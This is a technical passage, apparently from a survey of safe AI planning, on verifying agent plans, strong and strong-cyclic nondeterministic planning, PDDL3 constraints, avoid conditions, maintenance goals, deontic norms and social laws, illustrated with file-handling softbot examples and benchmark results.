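Gordon proved that some kinds of learning can't break a property that the plan already satisfies. The simplest is removing options, either by deleting an arrow or by taking actions off its label. If L(S) is the set of sequences that the old plan S allows and S′ is the new plan, then

L(S′) ⊆ L(S)

The new plan allows only sequences that the old one allowed, so it still satisfies the property. This proof holds for any property and any number of agents. If the lander's transmitter breaks, for example, the lander can delete its transmit action without checking the property again. The proof also covers a useless plan that allows no sequences at all, so Gordon noted that the agent must separately check that it still has something to do.

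An agent can also move an action from one arrow to another that leaves the same state. If the second arrow already exists, or leads straight back to that state, the move preserves invariance because it doesn't make any new action reachable. But it can break a response property. If an action that used to take the agent towards a required response now leads back to the state where it started, the agent can repeat that action forever and never respond.

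When each agent keeps its own plan, even the guarantee for invariance fails, because a move that is harmless in one plan can open a new route in the combined plan. No general guarantee covers adding arrows or actions, so the agent has to check those changes.

### Checking only what changed

If the old plan passed and learning has only added an action to an existing arrow, the agent can test that action alone. For an invariance property, it checks whether the property forbids the new action. For a response property, it rejects an action that would require a new response or might let the agent bypass an existing one. These shortcuts apply to a single agent or to a team that shares one plan.

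Gordon timed them on random plans for three agents with 12 joint actions. The table gives average times in seconds over 30 runs:

| Property and method | 25 states per agent | 45 states per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance, full check | 0.0235 | 0.205 |
| Invariance, new action only | 0.000001 | 0.000002 |
| Response, full check | 96.6 | 2,870.8 |
| Response, search from the changed part | 94.7 | 2,423.6 |
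| Response, new action only | 0.000007 | 0.000006 |

Gordon reports that the response shortcut was half a billion times faster than the full check on the larger plans. The figure is accurate, but the comparison favors the shortcut because the full check ran extra searches to find violations, an average of 12,553 in those plans, whereas the shortcut only accepts or rejects the change. In separate runs with a different learning change that caused no violations, the full check took 0.77 seconds. The shortcut would still be more than 100,000 times faster than that.

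The shortcut is also overcautious. A third of its answers were wrong for the smaller plans and half for the larger ones, always because it rejected a harmless change. Gordon argues that an agent could test a long series of alternatives in the time a full check takes. This is reasonable if many changes would work, but not if the agent needs a particular one.

### Who defines harm, and which rule wins

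Friday's designers assigned penalties to some harms, such as keeping colleagues waiting, and its users could prohibit others. Gordon also expected users to define the properties, but her system treats every harm as a forbidden pattern of actions and assigns no penalties. Someone has to write each pattern in temporal logic or as an automaton, which is much harder than filling in Friday's form.

The form let each user control their own agent. But a badly timed delay mostly harms the other people at the meeting. Friday's decisions reflected those people's interests mainly through the designers' estimates of what their time was worth.

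If a prohibition conflicts with a requirement, Friday obeys the prohibition. Scerri and colleagues point out that a designer could reverse this order, and that the agent can detect the conflict and tell the user. Gordon's agents can avoid conflicts more easily, because they can always reject a change and keep the old plan, which satisfied every property. This doesn't help when circumstances change and the old plan no longer works. Gordon left the repair of such plans to future research.

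### Errors in the model and harms no one listed

Both sets of proofs apply to a model, which may differ from the real world. Friday's designers assumed that users always answered correctly, so that someone who asked for a 15-minute delay would arrive 15 minutes later. They also varied the weights in the reward function. Small changes near the values they used had little effect on the policy, but the policy changed sharply at some other values.

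Gordon's automata describe which actions an agent takes, but not what those actions do. A property that forbids the action "delete" would permit a rename that destroys the old thesis. The lander would satisfy its response property by performing the "receive" action, even if the samples had fallen on the ground. The 1994 constraints were better in this respect, because they protect a condition such as readable(f) from any action whose description includes the damage.

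The constraints in Electric Elves couldn't express some of its harms. Users felt they had less privacy with their location always on the web, and the security of the credit card numbers that Friday used to order lunch was also a concern. Some users began arriving a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and delayed the meeting. A constraint on Friday's meeting decisions could mention only what the model contained, such as times, places and replies. Tambe later returned to the subject with other colleagues in *Asimovian Multiagents* (Schurr, Varakantham et al., 2006), which applied Asimov's laws to teams of people and agents after unexpected failures in such teams.

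One of Gordon's examples shows how hard it is to list harms in advance. During a power shortage in New York in 1991, the telephone company AT&T tried to help by connecting its generators to the local grid. The grid overloaded and AT&T lost its own power, which brought down its regional network and then communications across the country. Air traffic control also failed, and flights stopped nationwide. To prevent this with a verified property, someone would have had to foresee that connecting the generators to the grid could stop air traffic.

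## Strong and strong-cyclic plans, from 1998

Friday's designers had to give it a probability for every outcome, even though its guarantee about forbidden states depended only on which outcomes were possible. Nondeterministic planning uses each action's possible outcomes without probabilities, and the agent observes which outcome occurred before choosing its next action. Nau (2012), in *Planning Based on Model Checking*, recommends this approach when accurate probabilities aren't available, and gives a gripper dropping its load and a road closure as examples of what can go wrong.

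### Three kinds of plan

In classical planning, an action *a* in a state *s* has one result, but here it has a set of possible results, γ(s, a). A fixed list of actions may not work, because the right second step can depend on the result of the first. The planner therefore returns a policy, which gives an action for each state the agent might reach.

Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues (2003), in *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, distinguished three kinds of plan:

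- **Weak plan:** at least one possible run reaches the goal.
- **Strong plan:** every possible run reaches the goal.
- **Strong-cyclic plan:** the agent may go round in circles, but wherever it ends up, the plan still offers a way to the goal.

Three of the four researchers, Cimatti, Roveri and Traverso, had developed the main ideas in two 1998 papers. *Strong Planning in Non-Deterministic Domains via Model Checking* gave a procedure that finds a strong plan whenever one exists. *Automatic OBDD-Based Generation of Universal Plans in Non-Deterministic Domains* added trial and error, such as trying to pick up a block until it works, for problems that have no strong plan.

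### Working backwards through every outcome

The strong algorithm grows a set of states from which success is certain. It starts with the goal states and repeatedly adds any state that has an action whose outcomes are all in the set already:

T₀ = the goal states

Tᵢ₊₁ = Tᵢ ∪ {s : some available action *a* has γ(s, a) ⊆ Tᵢ}

The algorithm stops when a round adds no new states, which is called reaching a fixed point. A strong plan exists if and only if the initial state is in the final set. The policy for each state is the action that got it into the set, and a state added in round *i* is at most *i* steps from the goal.

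Suppose a softbot has to get a thesis onto another machine. It can upload the file to a relay service, which puts it on server A or server B. The set begins with the states in which the file has arrived. Round one adds "on A" and "on B", because the other machine can reliably download from either server. Round two adds the starting state, because both outcomes of uploading are now in the set. The strong plan is to upload the file, see which server it went to and download it from there.

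If the other machine can't reach server B, the first round adds only "on A". Uploading might put the file on B, so the starting state never enters the set. A plan that relies on the file landing on A is then only a weak plan. An algorithm for weak plans would accept it, because such an algorithm requires only one of an action's outcomes to be in the set.

### Retrying over an unreliable link

Now suppose the softbot has only a direct link that sometimes drops the connection. Either the file arrives or nothing changes:

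γ(start, copy) = {arrived, start}

The starting state can't be added to the set, because copying can lead back to it and it isn't in the set yet. So there is no strong plan, although most people would just try copying again.

The strong-cyclic algorithm finds that solution by removing bad options instead of collecting good states. In Nau's version, it begins with every pair of a state and an action available there. It then removes two kinds of pair until nothing changes:

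1. Pairs that might lead to a state that is not a goal and has no remaining action.
2. Pairs from which the remaining actions offer no route to the goal.

If the starting state still has an action at the end, the algorithm discards actions that make no progress towards the goal and keeps one action for each state. In this example, copying might lead back to the starting state, but that state still has an action and a route to the goal. The algorithm therefore keeps this state-action pair, and the policy is to copy until the file arrives.

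If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that the first *k* tries all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks towards zero. The average number of tries, E, follows from the fact that a failure puts the softbot back where it began:

E = 1 + (1 − p)E, so E = 1/p

With p = 0.2, the softbot needs five tries on average. There is still an 11% chance that the first ten all fail, and no fixed number of tries is certain to be enough.

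A small change to the link removes this plan. Suppose a dropped connection can also corrupt the source file, and no other good copy exists:

γ(start, copy) = {arrived, start, corrupted}

The goal can't be reached from the corrupted state, so that state is left with no actions. The algorithm then removes copying from the starting state, because copying might corrupt the file. This leaves the starting state with no actions either, so no strong-cyclic plan exists.

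If each try has a probability *c* of corrupting the source, the softbot eventually succeeds with probability p/(p + c). With p = 0.2 and c = 0.01, it would succeed about 95% of the time and lose the thesis about once in 21 jobs, although each try carries only a 1% risk. Like Friday's algorithm, this one would reject the plan no matter how small *c* was.

A reliable local backup would solve the problem. The softbot could back up the thesis, then keep trying to copy it until it succeeded, restoring the source after any attempt that corrupted it. This plan is strong-cyclic because the goal can still be reached from every state the plan can lead to.

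### When retrying doesn't work

A strong-cyclic plan is certain to reach the goal only if the world is fair. Fairness means that if the softbot takes an action in the same state infinitely often, every possible outcome occurs infinitely often, so it can't get the bad outcome every time.

In *Principles of AI Planning*, Nebel and Mattmüller (2014) illustrate this with hitting a coconut until it breaks. They note that if every outcome has a probability above zero, a strong-cyclic plan reaches its goal with probability 1. But an opponent who chose the outcomes could keep the coconut intact forever. *Qualitative Numeric Planning* (2019) describes strong plans as winning strategies against an adversary and strong-cyclic plans as winning strategies against nature.

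The fairness assumption doesn't always hold for a softbot, because repeated failures often have a common cause. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a firewall blocks every transfer, and otherwise each try has an even chance of success. After ten failures, the probability that the firewall is blocking transfers has risen to 99%, and another try is almost pointless. The planner can't account for this if its model has no fluent for the firewall, because every try then seems to start from the same state.

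A nonzero chance of success on every try doesn't guarantee eventual success either if the chance keeps falling. If a request to a server starts with a one-half chance of success, and that chance halves after each request, there is a 29% chance that no request ever succeeds. Here too, the model treats different situations as one state.

Even in a fair world, a strong-cyclic plan can repeat a loop any number of times before it reaches its goal. The Electric Elves agent that delayed a meeting almost 50 times was stuck in a loop of this kind, and each repetition inconvenienced its colleagues. For required states, Scerri and colleagues' algorithm was stricter than strong-cyclic planning, because it didn't accept such loops.

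A designer can also choose which actions to treat as fair. In *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions*, Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues (2021) let the designer write assumptions of the form A/B, where A and B are sets of actions. If the agent keeps repeating an action from A in the same state forever, but uses actions from B only finitely often, every outcome of the repeated action must keep occurring. For example, the designer could put deleting a temporary file in A and creating one in B, because repeated deletion will eventually clear all the files provided the softbot doesn't keep creating new ones. With no assumptions, the planner looks for a strong plan.

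### Removing forbidden states first

These guarantees all concern reaching the goal, so a strong plan can do damage in every possible run. For example, the one-step rename that destroys the old thesis is a strong plan because its only outcome satisfies the goal.

To prevent this, the planner can take a set D of forbidden states out of the calculation before it starts:

T₀ = the goal states outside D

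Tᵢ₊₁ = Tᵢ ∪ {s ∉ D : some available action *a* has γ(s, a) ⊆ Tᵢ}

No forbidden state can now enter the set. The policy uses only actions whose outcomes all stay in the set, so no run can reach a forbidden state.

Return to the relay service, and suppose the other machine already has a thesis.txt containing the old text. Downloading the new file will overwrite it unless the softbot first moves the old text to backup.txt. The table shows which states the algorithm adds in each round, with and without a ban on losing the old text:

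| Round | No forbidden states | Losing the old text forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | New file arrived, old text lost or safe | New file arrived, old text safe |
| 1 | New file on A or B, old text moved or not | New file on A or B, old text moved |
| 2 | Start, old text moved or not | New file on A or B, old text not moved; start, old text moved |
| 3 | Nothing | Start, old text not moved |

Without the ban, the planner finds a two-step plan that always destroys the old text. The shortest plan that obeys the ban has three steps and always keeps the text. For strong-cyclic plans, the planner removes the forbidden states, then prunes any action that might lead to one.

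This method can express a don't-disturb constraint directly if D contains every state in which a protected condition that was true at the start has become false. The constraint then holds whichever of their possible effects the actions have. Weld and Etzioni's planner could not guarantee this because it assumed predictable effects.

For a restore constraint, the planner would remove only the untidy states from T₀ and leave the rest available. A state in which the softbot has printed a file but not compressed it again would no longer count as a goal, so the softbot would have to continue. This also avoids the weakness of the 1994 two-phase algorithm, which could commit to making a mess it couldn't clean up. If no tidy plan exists, the planner can put the untidy goal states back and run again, since goals take priority over tidiness.

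Removing D also means that safety doesn't depend on fairness. If the firewall blocks every transfer, a strong-cyclic plan never delivers the thesis, but it still never enters a forbidden state. The protection fails only if the model omits a possible outcome or D omits a kind of harm. Someone still has to describe D, which later planning languages made easier.

Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, studied avoidance without any goal. They call a state unsafe if no policy can guarantee avoiding the forbidden states from there. One of their algorithms works backwards from the forbidden states, marking as unsafe any state in which every action might lead to an unsafe one. Engineers can use this to test a policy that an agent has learned, because it can show where the policy takes an unnecessary risk.

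That backward method takes linear time but is too slow in practice, because there are usually too many unsafe states. An earlier algorithm, TarjanSafe, is usually fast, but Schmalz and Jain found problems with 2d + 2 states on which it has to follow 2ᵈ paths. With d = 30, that means 62 states and more than a billion paths. Their algorithm, iPI, starts from an existing policy and changes it as little as possible. Its worst-case running time is polynomial in the number of states. It performed about as well as TarjanSafe on the older test problems and scaled exponentially better on one based on the game Flappy Bird.

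Schmalz and Jain also show how to use an ordinary planner for this job. They turn each forbidden state into a trap, where every action leads back to the same state. A strong-cyclic plan can't enter a trap because the goal can't be reached from there. A designer who combined this with a real goal would also have to exclude forbidden states from the goal states, or the plan could still include the destructive rename.

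### How far the planners have come

The number of states doubles with every fluent, so 100 fluents give about 10³⁰ states, too many for a planner to list. Finding strong or strong-cyclic plans takes exponential time in the worst case. Cimatti and colleagues' planner, MBP, used techniques from symbolic model checking, which represent large sets of states as compact formulas.

PRP, a planner introduced in *Improved Non-deterministic Planning by Exploiting State Relevance* (2012), relies on classical planning instead. It first treats each action's outcome as a choice, which turns the task into a classical problem. It solves that problem, then plans for each outcome the first plan left out, and continues until every outcome has a plan. PRP uses regression to keep only the facts relevant to each step. As *Compact Policies for Fully-Observable Non-Deterministic Planning as SAT* (2018) points out,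 this can make the policy exponentially smaller.

PRP's creators rebuilt it as PR2. *PRP Rebooted* (Muise, McIlraith and Beck, 2023) compared five planners on 800 problems in 18 groups, allowing an hour for each problem. Each planner's score was the sum of the shares of problems it solved in each group, so the maximum was 18. PR2 scored 17.75, PRP 13.65 and the best of the others 11.34. PRP solved only five problems that PR2 didn't. The result is more convincing because the test included problems that rival teams had published to show their own planners' strengths.

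Those tests were for strong-cyclic plans. For strong plans, Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin returned to the backward fixed point in *FONDANT* (2026). In their planning language, extra true facts never stop a plan from working, so their planner stores only the smallest sets of facts that are enough for success. It solved all 213 test problems that had strong plans, each within 12.2 seconds. PR2 solved 204 within the half-hour limit and was often faster on the easier problems.

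In two groups of the original problems, only three of the 30 problems had strong plans until the researchers removed outcomes in which an action simply fails. An agent that insists on a strong plan would therefore refuse many ordinary jobs.

FONDANT also finds best-effort policies, which always exist. A policy is best-effort if no other policy succeeds in all the same cases and at least one more. From each state, FONDANT's policy follows a strong plan if there is one and a weak plan otherwise.

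That is a reasonable way to pursue a goal but a poor way to respect a prohibition. The best-effort policy is to copy the thesis even over the link that can corrupt the source, because the copy might arrive. Removing the corrupted state from the set doesn't prevent this, since a weak plan needs only one good outcome. The planner would have to remove every action that might lead to a forbidden state. Without a backup, the softbot would then have no way to copy the thesis, so it should refuse the order.

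## Constraints over a whole plan: maintenance goals and PDDL3

Forbidden states are easy to remove from a search once someone has described them, but early planning languages offered little help in describing them. DeCoste (1991) observed that research on general-purpose planners had focused on achieving desired facts, with little concern for preventing undesired ones. Mark Drummond's behavioural constraints of 1989 were an exception, and could require a condition to hold over a particular period. Weld and Etzioni contrasted them with their own rule, which forbids only new violations.

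In the 1990s Fahiem Bacchus and Froduald Kabanza worked on temporally extended goals. Unlike a classical goal, which describes only the last state of a plan, a temporally extended goal is a formula about the whole sequence of states. It can include both "have a printout at the end" and "keep the thesis readable throughout".

### Always, eventually and until

These formulas use the operators of temporal logic, two of which appeared in Gordon's properties for learning agents. If s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on are the states in order, then at position *j*:

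- **Always φ**, written □φ, means that φ is true in sⱼ and in every later state.
- **Eventually φ**, written ◇φ, means that φ is true in sⱼ or in some later state.
- **φ until ψ** means that ψ is true in sⱼ or some later state, and φ is true in every state from sⱼ up to that one.

The formula "readable(O) until on-tape(O)" requires a softbot to keep the old thesis readable until a copy is on tape. It also requires the softbot to make the copy, because the second condition in an "until" formula must eventually become true. Once the copy is on tape, the formula has no effect, and the softbot may destroy both versions. Lasting protection requires □(readable(O) ∨ on-tape(O)).

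### The operators in PDDL3

For the 2006 planning competition, Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, extended the shared language PDDL with constraints on a plan's trajectory. The main ones are below, with examples for a softbot:

| Constraint | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| always φ | φ is true in every state, including the first | Every valuable file is on disk or on tape |
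| sometime φ | φ is true in at least one state | The backup tape is mounted at some point |
| at-most-once φ | φ is true during at most one unbroken stretch | The archive is open only once |
| sometime-before φ ψ | If φ is true, ψ was true in an earlier state | A file is on tape before it leaves the disk |
| sometime-after φ ψ | Whenever φ is true, ψ is true then or later | If a file becomes public, its owner gets a notice |
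| always-within *t* φ ψ | Whenever φ is true, ψ is true within *t* steps | A full disk has free space again within ten steps |

The choice of modal operator affects which plans satisfy a constraint. A plan that archives a file, deletes it from the disk and then erases the tape satisfies the sometime-before constraint in the table but violates the always constraint.

A modeller can put constraints in the domain description, where they apply to every problem in that domain. Gerevini and Long suggested this for safety conditions, legal rules and operating procedures, which an agent could physically break but must not. This is close to the standing rule that Weld and Etzioni wanted. These constraints can cover the whole plan, whereas in the 1998 version of PDDL, Weld and Etzioni's backup constraint applied only at the end.

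Gerevini and Long left "until" out of PDDL3 and did not let users nest one operator inside another, partly to spare competitors extra work. They also omitted "next", which refers to the following state, because when several parts of a plan run at once, that state may reflect a change unrelated to the condition.

### When one file is already lost

In PDDL3 the backup rule looks like this:

`(always (forall (?f - file) (imply (valuable ?f) (or (on-disk ?f) (on-tape ?f)))))`

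If a valuable file was lost last year, the formula is false in the first state and no plan can satisfy it. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that first checks for this situation and, if it finds it, declares the problem unsolvable. A softbot with this rule would therefore refuse every order, even one to print a recipe. A don't-disturb constraint avoids this difficulty because it ignores the lost file and still protects the others.

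PDDL3 can imitate Weld and Etzioni's 1994 backup constraint with an extra fluent, safe-at-start(f), that is true of every file on disk or tape when the order arrives and that no action changes. Replacing valuable(f) with safe-at-start(f) gives the same protection, but someone has to add the fluent and reset it for each order. The plain always constraint can protect a valuable file that first appears halfway through the plan, which the 1994 constraint can't.

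### Constraints that a plan may break at a cost

PDDL3 also has preferences, which a valid plan may violate. The user names each preference and gives it a weight, and the planner looks for a plan whose violations have a low total weight. The expression `is-violated` counts the violations of a named preference.

That count depends on where the user puts the words "for all". In Gerevini and Long's example, some tourists would like to visit Paris. If the user writes a single preference that every tourist visit Paris, the count is 1 whether one tourist misses out or fifty do. With a separate preference for each tourist, the count is the number of tourists who miss out.

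For files, the first version would be dangerous, because once one file is lost the full penalty applies and losing the others adds nothing to it. With a separate preference for each file, a file that was lost before the plan began adds the same amount to every plan's metric, so it doesn't affect which plan is chosen. This also avoids the problem of the lost file, but the protection is weaker. If losing a file adds 100 to the metric and archiving it adds 120, the optimal plan is to lose it.

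The obvious remedy is a very large weight, but Gerevini and Long point out that the user may not know how large the competing costs could become. They suggest a metric that keeps the competing cost below 1. For a constraint C and a plan that takes time *t*, the planner minimises

is-violated(C) + (1 − 1/t)

A plan that satisfies C and takes 1,000 time units has a value of 0.999, while a plan that violates C and takes two units has a value of 1.5, and lower is better. As long as every plan takes at least one unit, any plan that satisfies C ranks above any plan that violates it, and time only breaks ties. The sum therefore puts C strictly above time, just as Asimov's laws put one law strictly above the next.

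PDDL3 does not measure how badly a plan breaks a constraint, so a plan that makes a private file public for a second gets the same penalty as one that leaves it public for a month. Gerevini and Long proposed that a later version measure how long a violation lasts.

A hard constraint is the safer choice for preventing an irreparable loss, provided that the starting state satisfies it. Preferences suit goals such as tidiness and convenience, where a user would rather have an imperfect plan than none.

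### Three ways to enforce a constraint

Most planners do not support temporal formulas, so researchers often compile the constraints away. They translate the problem into an ordinary one whose plans are exactly those that satisfy the constraints.

One translation uses an automaton, which needs two locations for "always not φ". The automaton stays in the first location while φ is false and moves to the second when φ becomes true. An extra fluent records the location, and no plan can continue from the second. Formulas about order need more memory, such as a fluent that records whether a file has ever been on tape.

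Another translation uses regression. To keep a fluent *f* true, the compiler adds this precondition to each action *a*:

M ∨ (f ∧ ¬B)

M is the condition under which *a* makes *f* true, and B is the condition under which *a* makes it false. In the thesis example, the rename gains the precondition readable(O) ∧ ¬named(O, thesis), the same condition that regression produced when readable(O) was part of the goal.

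A planner that searches forwards can also leave the problem unchanged and prune (discard) any state in which φ is true.

### Learning where harm becomes unavoidable

Simple pruning discards a state only once the harm has occurred. For example, a softbot might have to free disk space without losing a thesis. If it uses the last blank tape to archive a small log file, it can then free enough space only by deleting the thesis. The thesis still exists at that point, so a planner that uses simple pruning keeps the state and searches everything that could follow it.

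Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, developed ways to recognise such states earlier. An avoid condition φ is a formula that must be false in every state of the plan. They extended the existing concept of a trap, a set of states that contains no goal state and that no action leaves. In their version, actions can leave the set, but only into states where φ is true, so an agent in the trap can't reach the goal without making φ true.

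The planner learns traps from failures. When it has explored a group of states and pruned every way out, it looks for a short description that covers them. It begins with one fact that conflicts with the goal, here "the disk is too full". This fact alone is not a trap, because the softbot might still archive the thesis and delete it from the disk, so the planner adds "the thesis is not on tape" and then "no blank tape is left". When all three facts hold, every action either preserves them or loses the thesis. From then on the planner skips any state with those three facts, whatever else is on the disk.

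A second method builds traps before the search. It lists every combination of, say, two facts, and repeatedly crosses out any that permits a safe goal state or a safe escape, until only traps remain. Building traps from combinations of four or more facts usually took too long. Another method, abstraction, groups similar states into blocks and checks whether every route from a block to the goal passes through φ.

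They tested the methods on ten groups of problems. In six, they took conditions that earlier modellers had buried in the action descriptions and stated them separately. In the other four, which involved transport, they banned certain combinations of roads. Each attempt had half an hour and 4 GB of memory. The table shows how many problems each method solved:

| Method | Find any plan (573 problems) | Find a cheapest plan (573) | Prove that no plan exists (290) |
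|---|---|---|---|
| Compile into preconditions | 43 | 34 | 37 |
| Compile into an automaton | 93 | 110 | 40 |
| Compile into derived facts | 152 | Not tested | 65 |
| Simple pruning | 271 | 192 | 83 |
| Pruning with two-fact and learned traps | 279 | 198 | 139 |

Traps helped only slightly when a safe plan existed. In three of the ten groups, the only states that ruled out a safe plan were ordinary dead ends and those where φ was already true, so there was little for the planner to predict. Traps helped much more in proving that no safe plan exists. On one such problem, simple pruning visited 36.4 million times as many states as the version with traps. One form of abstraction also did fairly well, completing 101 of these proofs, but it took so long to build that the planner found plans for only 139 of the solvable problems.

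That gain matters for a softbot that has to refuse unsafe orders, because Weld and Etzioni's planner might search forever instead of refusing. However, the researchers generated the road bans to make φ hard to avoid, and ordinary rules about files might produce fewer traps.

Compilation performed poorly partly because the standard translator used to prepare the problems could expand a formula exponentially, and with preconditions it had to do so for every action.

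### Faster compilers in 2025 and 2026

A regression compiler called TCORE had become the leading method by 2021, but it first writes out a separate action for every combination of objects. Mantenoglou and colleagues avoided this with two compilers that work on general action descriptions such as "rename file *f*". LiftedTCORE uses regression, while LCC lets each action run and blocks all further actions if that action broke a constraint. LCC also runs a final check to catch violations by the last action.

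On 280 new problems, their compiled versions had seven or eight actions on average, compared with about 21,000 for TCORE. For constraints about named objects, LCC took 0.003 seconds to compile a problem and TCORE took 4.5 seconds. But the number of problems solved was similar (246 with LCC, 245 with TCORE and 238 with LiftedTCORE), because the planner that ran afterwards wrote out all the combinations anyway. TCORE was still the best choice for problems with hundreds of constraints.

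An automaton compiler couldn't handle two of the seven kinds of problem. It solved 158 of the 200 problems in the other five kinds, while LCC and TCORE each solved 173, so the gap is smaller there than in the overall totals.

*When Automata Meet Streams* (2026) extends automata to robots that generate possible grasps and positions while they plan. Each added constraint increased compilation time by roughly 30 to 80 milliseconds. Six older PDDL3 tasks were each tested in five versions with different numbers of constraints, up to 128. The new compiler and three existing ones, including TCORE, all solved every version within three minutes. For problems of this size, planners can now enforce a long list of rules quickly, but writing the right list is as hard as it was in 1994.

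### Keeping a condition true when others interfere

All of these methods assume that only the agent changes the world. *Maintenance Goals of Agents in a Dynamic Environment* (Baral, Eiter and colleagues, 2004) considers an agent that has to keep a customer service inbox empty while messages keep arriving. The goal □empty fails with the first message. A weaker goal, □◇empty, requires only that the inbox always eventually become empty again, but if messages arrive fast enough, even a diligent agent will fail. The formula also can't distinguish that agent from one that never tries, because it doesn't separate the agent's actions from outside events.

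Their alternative, k-maintainability, is defined over all the states that the agent's policy and outside events could together produce. The policy k-maintains a set of desired states E if, from every one of those states, following it without interference is certain to reach E within *k* steps. After an interruption, the agent gets a new allowance of *k* steps from its current state.

Baral and colleagues illustrate this with two buffers that hold up to three objects each, and compare the example to a program that keeps an upload area clear by moving files to other directories. New objects arrive in the first buffer. The agent can move an object to the second buffer or process one already there. Its goal is to keep the first buffer empty. In the worst case both buffers are full, so the agent must process three objects to make room and then move the other three. The goal is therefore 6-maintainable,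 although a steady stream of arrivals could keep the first buffer from ever being empty.

To find such a policy, their algorithm computes the states from which the agent can reach E within *k* of its own actions, and excludes any from which an outside event could lead to a state without that guarantee. It runs in time polynomial in the number of states, which doubles with each added fluent.

The definition doesn't specify how often the agent will get *k* quiet steps, and on a busy server it might never get six. The definition also suits only conditions that the agent can repair, such as an empty inbox. The agent needs an always constraint for harms it can't undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file or letting people read a private document that was public for three steps.

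Rodney's standing order to keep a shared directory group-readable would be 1-maintainable, since a single `chmod` command can restore all the permissions. The policy would meet the definition even though it would make a file group-readable again after a co-author had made it private.

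## Planning under norms: prohibitions, duties and permissions

Rodney's planner represented its user's standing order but not the co-author's conflicting wish for privacy. Researchers who study planning with norms, explicit rules about what an agent must, must not or may do, expect such conflicts. A plan can break a norm and still be valid. A norm can also apply only in certain circumstances, or specify what the agent should do after it has broken another norm.

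*Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) gives the example of Andy, who must go to work every weekday unless he has permission to take a day off. He must not share work information with other companies, but he must share information about a joint project with one of them. The method looks for a set of non-conflicting norms that includes the most important ones. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) deals with new norms that keep arriving, as when your sister tells you not to help her cook and weeks later asks for help with the vegetables.

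Weld and Etzioni's 1994 backup constraint stopped a softbot from deleting even a useless core dump. The file's owner had no way to grant an exception, which a permission would have allowed.

### What to do after breaking a rule

In deontic logic, the logic of obligation, O(p) means "p ought to be true". A prohibition on p is O(¬p), and p is permitted when O(¬p) does not hold.

Suppose a softbot must not delete logs, but must notify the owner if it does. The second rule is a contrary-to-duty norm, which applies only after a violation. The owner also wants no false alarms, so the softbot should send no notice if it has deleted nothing. Then a careless wildcard deletes some logs. With d for "the softbot deletes logs" and n for "it notifies the owner", the situation is:

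1. O(¬d)
2. O(¬d → ¬n)
3. d → O(n)
4. d

In standard deontic logic, O(p) and O(p → q) together imply O(q). Lines 1 and 2 therefore give O(¬n), while lines 3 and 4 give O(n). This is a contradiction in the logic, although the softbot should clearly send the notice.

One remedy is a two-place obligation operator, where O(n | d) means "given d, n ought to be true". The duty to stay silent then applies when the logs are intact, and the duty to notify when they are not. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) uses a situation-dependent operator for this reason.

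Ordinary conflicts between norms also cause problems. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, describe "normative explosion". If an agent has two obligations that it can't meet together, the standard rules of deontic logic combine them into an obligation to do the impossible. Anything follows from an impossibility, so every action becomes obligatory, even a harmful one such as erasing the disk.

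A hard ban on deleting logs avoids the contradiction, but the duty to notify then has no effect, because no valid plan triggers it. PDDL3 preferences work better here. If the penalty is 100 for deleting logs and 30 for failing to notify, a plan that deletes them without notifying has a total penalty of 130, while one that deletes them and notifies has a penalty of 100.

### Laws that keep agents out of each other's way

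*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) studies social laws, which are rules that designers choose in advance so that many agents can share an environment. Like traffic rules, a good social law lets each agent pursue its own goal without negotiating with the others.

*Automated Verification of Social Law Robustness in STRIPS* (Karpas, Shleyfman and Tennenholtz, 2017) represents a social law as a set of edits to a planning problem in which each agent has its own goal. The designer can remove actions, add preconditions, or mark a precondition as one the agent should wait for. A law is robust if every agent reaches its goal no matter which individual plans the agents choose or what order their steps run in. A stricter definition requires each agent to reach its goal even if the others try to prevent it.

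Their program checks a law by searching for a case where it fails. It gives each agent a private copy of the world and adds one shared copy. A planner then looks for individual plans that all succeed in the private copies but collide or get stuck in the shared one. If no such plans exist, the law is robust.

In a test on a crossroads, cars crashed when there was no law. When cars had to wait for the space ahead to clear, the planner found a deadlock. It found another when each car had to yield to the one on its right, because four cars arriving together would all wait forever. The law that passed the test required only cars from the north and south to yield, and prohibited any car from entering a blocked intersection.

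Nir, Shleyfman and Karpas (2020), in *Automated Synthesis of Social Laws in STRIPS*, used a program to create a social law by searching through sets of banned actions. With 800 actions there are 2⁸⁰⁰ possible sets, but each failure narrows the search, because a robust law must ban at least one of the actions involved in it. A failure with 30 steps therefore leaves at most 30 bans to try next. The program also drops any set of bans that prevents an agent from reaching its goal, since adding more bans can't make the goal reachable.

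The best of eight search methods settled 18 of 91 test problems, and all eight together settled 22, including four for which no robust law exists. Some laws were needlessly strict. On one problem, one method's law banned 142 actions and another's banned only 29. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz had already argued in *Minimal Social Laws* (1998) for restricting agents as little as possible, so that they can adapt when their abilities or goals change.

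*Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026) extends social laws to settings with uncertain outcomes and rewards. Let E be the reward an agent expects if it plans as though it were alone, and α the share of E it is sure to keep, on average, when all the others plan the same way. A designer can compare laws by α × E. With invented numbers, a very low speed limit might give 1 × 20 = 20 and a higher limit 0.7 × 50 = 35, so the higher limit is better even though agents interfere with each other more.

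The guarantee assumes that every agent obeys. Fernandez and colleagues see this assumption as the main difference between social laws and norms. Social laws also protect only the agents' goals. If two softbots share a directory and neither has a goal that mentions the old thesis, a robust law can still let one overwrite it.

### Putting a price on violations

Some planners weigh norms against goals when they choose a plan. *Argumentation-based Reasoning about Plans, Maintenance Goals and Norms* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2019) treats the choice as an argument between competing reasons, while Kasenberg and Scheutz weigh norms and goals numerically.

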